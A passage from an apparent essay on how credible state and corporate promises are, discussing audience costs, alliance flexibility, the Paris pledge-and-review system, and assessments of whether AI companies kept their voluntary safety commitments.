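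Respondents in an experiment read a few sentences about an imaginary country, with no opposition party, press secretary or casualties. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked at real crises since 1945 for evidence that voters punish leaders who back down from threats, and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that would commit them unambiguously. Voters cared more about whether the policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier words, and they worried about national honour whether or not the leader had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents did not seem to understand that a democratic leader who made a threat had put his office at risk.

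If a president knows that he will lose office by backing down, he will make only the threats he means to carry out, and historians will find no president whom voters punished for an empty one. The absence of punished leaders therefore doesn't show that voters wouldn't punish them. This is the selection problem again, and here it may hide a real effect, a point Schultz (2001) made a decade before Snyder and Borghard. But selection cannot explain their finding that leaders thought it imprudent to make unmistakable threats. A president who feared losing office and wanted to convince an opponent should sometimes have made such a threat in order to expose himself to that penalty.

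Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on Cold War crises, extends the doubt about voters to every device for tying a government's hands. He argues that governments fear being dragged into the wrong war so much that they would rather have their commitments doubted than be bound by them. In his account, all alliances since 1945 contain flexible language that lets a member stay out of a war without violating the treaty, and given that language, there have been no clear violations. By the reasoning of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, this record is unimpressive because the treaties require so little.

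Reiter limits the claim to commitments to go to war, where a mistake can be catastrophic, and says that elsewhere actors will weigh credibility against flexibility. A binding promise to withdraw usually carries less risk than a binding promise to fight a nuclear power, which may be why Washington could accept an unconditional date for leaving Iraq. A pause is closer to Reiter's case, because a state that could not resume after its rival had done so might suffer a permanent loss. The promises to stop nuclear tests all left the states that made them free to start again.

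He thinks leaders prefer sinking costs, which means paying for something before anyone challenges the commitment. This leaves them free to change their minds. It also leaves the first section's inequality unchanged, because the promiser has already spent the money whether or not it keeps its word. The other side can learn from a sunk cost only that the promiser cared enough to pay.

### When an institution publishes the pledges

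Many modern agreements ask governments to write their own promises, which an international body then publishes and reviews. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each state submits its own plan, and nobody can compel it to carry the plan out. Publicity is supposed to pressure states to keep their promises. In the working paper *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision*, Melnick (2025) argues that publicity can instead make the pledges meaningless.

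His model has two kinds of leader. Honest leaders want what the median voter wants, while captured leaders serve special interests and find effort more burdensome. Voters cannot tell them apart. Suppose a voter thinks the two equally likely, and that 90 per cent of honest leaders would make an ambitious pledge but only 30 per cent of captured leaders would. An ambitious pledge then raises the voter's belief that the leader is honest from 50 to 75 per cent. But leaders give up nothing by pledging, so captured leaders have every reason to make ambitious pledges too. Once they do so as often as honest leaders, an ambitious pledge leaves the voter's belief at 50 per cent.

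In Melnick's equilibrium, leaders of both kinds make ambitious pledges equally often, and expected effort is no higher than it would be without the institution. Honest leaders have to prove themselves later through action that requires sacrifice. Making the institution's reports more accurate does not help, because the pledges they describe no longer distinguish honest leaders from the others.

Melnick offers a proof but no data. The leaders in his model choose between an ambitious pledge and a modest one, so the model does not directly represent vagueness. He suggests that it fits the vagueness of real climate plans, and cites a study by Tørstad and Wiborg that found that more ambiguous pledges under the Paris Agreement were also less ambitious. That study does not show that publication caused the ambiguity. Melnick's result also depends on pledges being easy to make. If leaders had to pay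 a deposit or pass a law first, captured leaders would have a reason to hold back, and voters could again learn something from a pledge.

### Scoring the AI companies

The closest thing to a sample of company promises is the set of voluntary commitments that sixteen AI developers made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights and help people recognise AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into a detailed checklist and scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on what it had publicly disclosed.

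The companies scored 53 per cent on average, and OpenAI scored highest with 83. They averaged 17 per cent on protecting model weights, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Companies may score low because they guard their weights badly or because they do not describe how they guard them, and a company with good security has some reason to keep quiet about it. The score therefore measures how much of a promise an outsider could confirm, which is lower than the share that companies kept, and perhaps much lower. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way that others can check.

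The Future of Life Institute has since had a panel of outside experts grade developers on a wider range of safety practices. In the December 2025 grades, no company scored above a C+. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and chose the criteria, and grades for general practice do not show whether a company kept a particular promise. Neither assessment tested a promise to stop, since none of the White House commitments required a company to halt anything.

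### Easy promises and hard ones

The studies most consistently support terms that put something outside the promiser's control, such as a zone its army may not enter or foreign troops in its way. They support publicity less, and it seems to help promises of restraint least. But nearly all the evidence on lasting peace comes from cease-fires, where the injured side could usually resume fighting. A weak country waiting for a garrison to leave cannot do this, and neither can a member of the public waiting for a company to stop training a model. Unless a guarantor backed the monitors, they would probably achieve less in these cases than Fortna's estimates suggest.

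A long record of kept promises, often offered as a substitute for enforcement, can be weaker evidence of reliability than one kept promise that was hard to keep. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable government keeps every easy promise, and an opportunistic one keeps 98 per cent of them because breaking them would gain it nothing. After A has kept twenty easy promises in a row, B should put the chance that A is reliable at only 60 per cent. If A instead keeps a single hard promise, one that a reliable government would keep nine times in ten and an opportunistic one three times in ten, B should raise that chance from 50 to 75 per cent.

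So an observer can learn more from when a promise became hard to keep than from how many years it has lasted. Israel's departure from the last third of Sinai, when keeping the treaty was hardest, is better evidence of reliability than the quiet stages before it. Likewise, if the American allegation of a secret Chinese test in 2020 is wrong, China's halt in nuclear testing is better evidence than the American halt, because China has had more to gain from another test.
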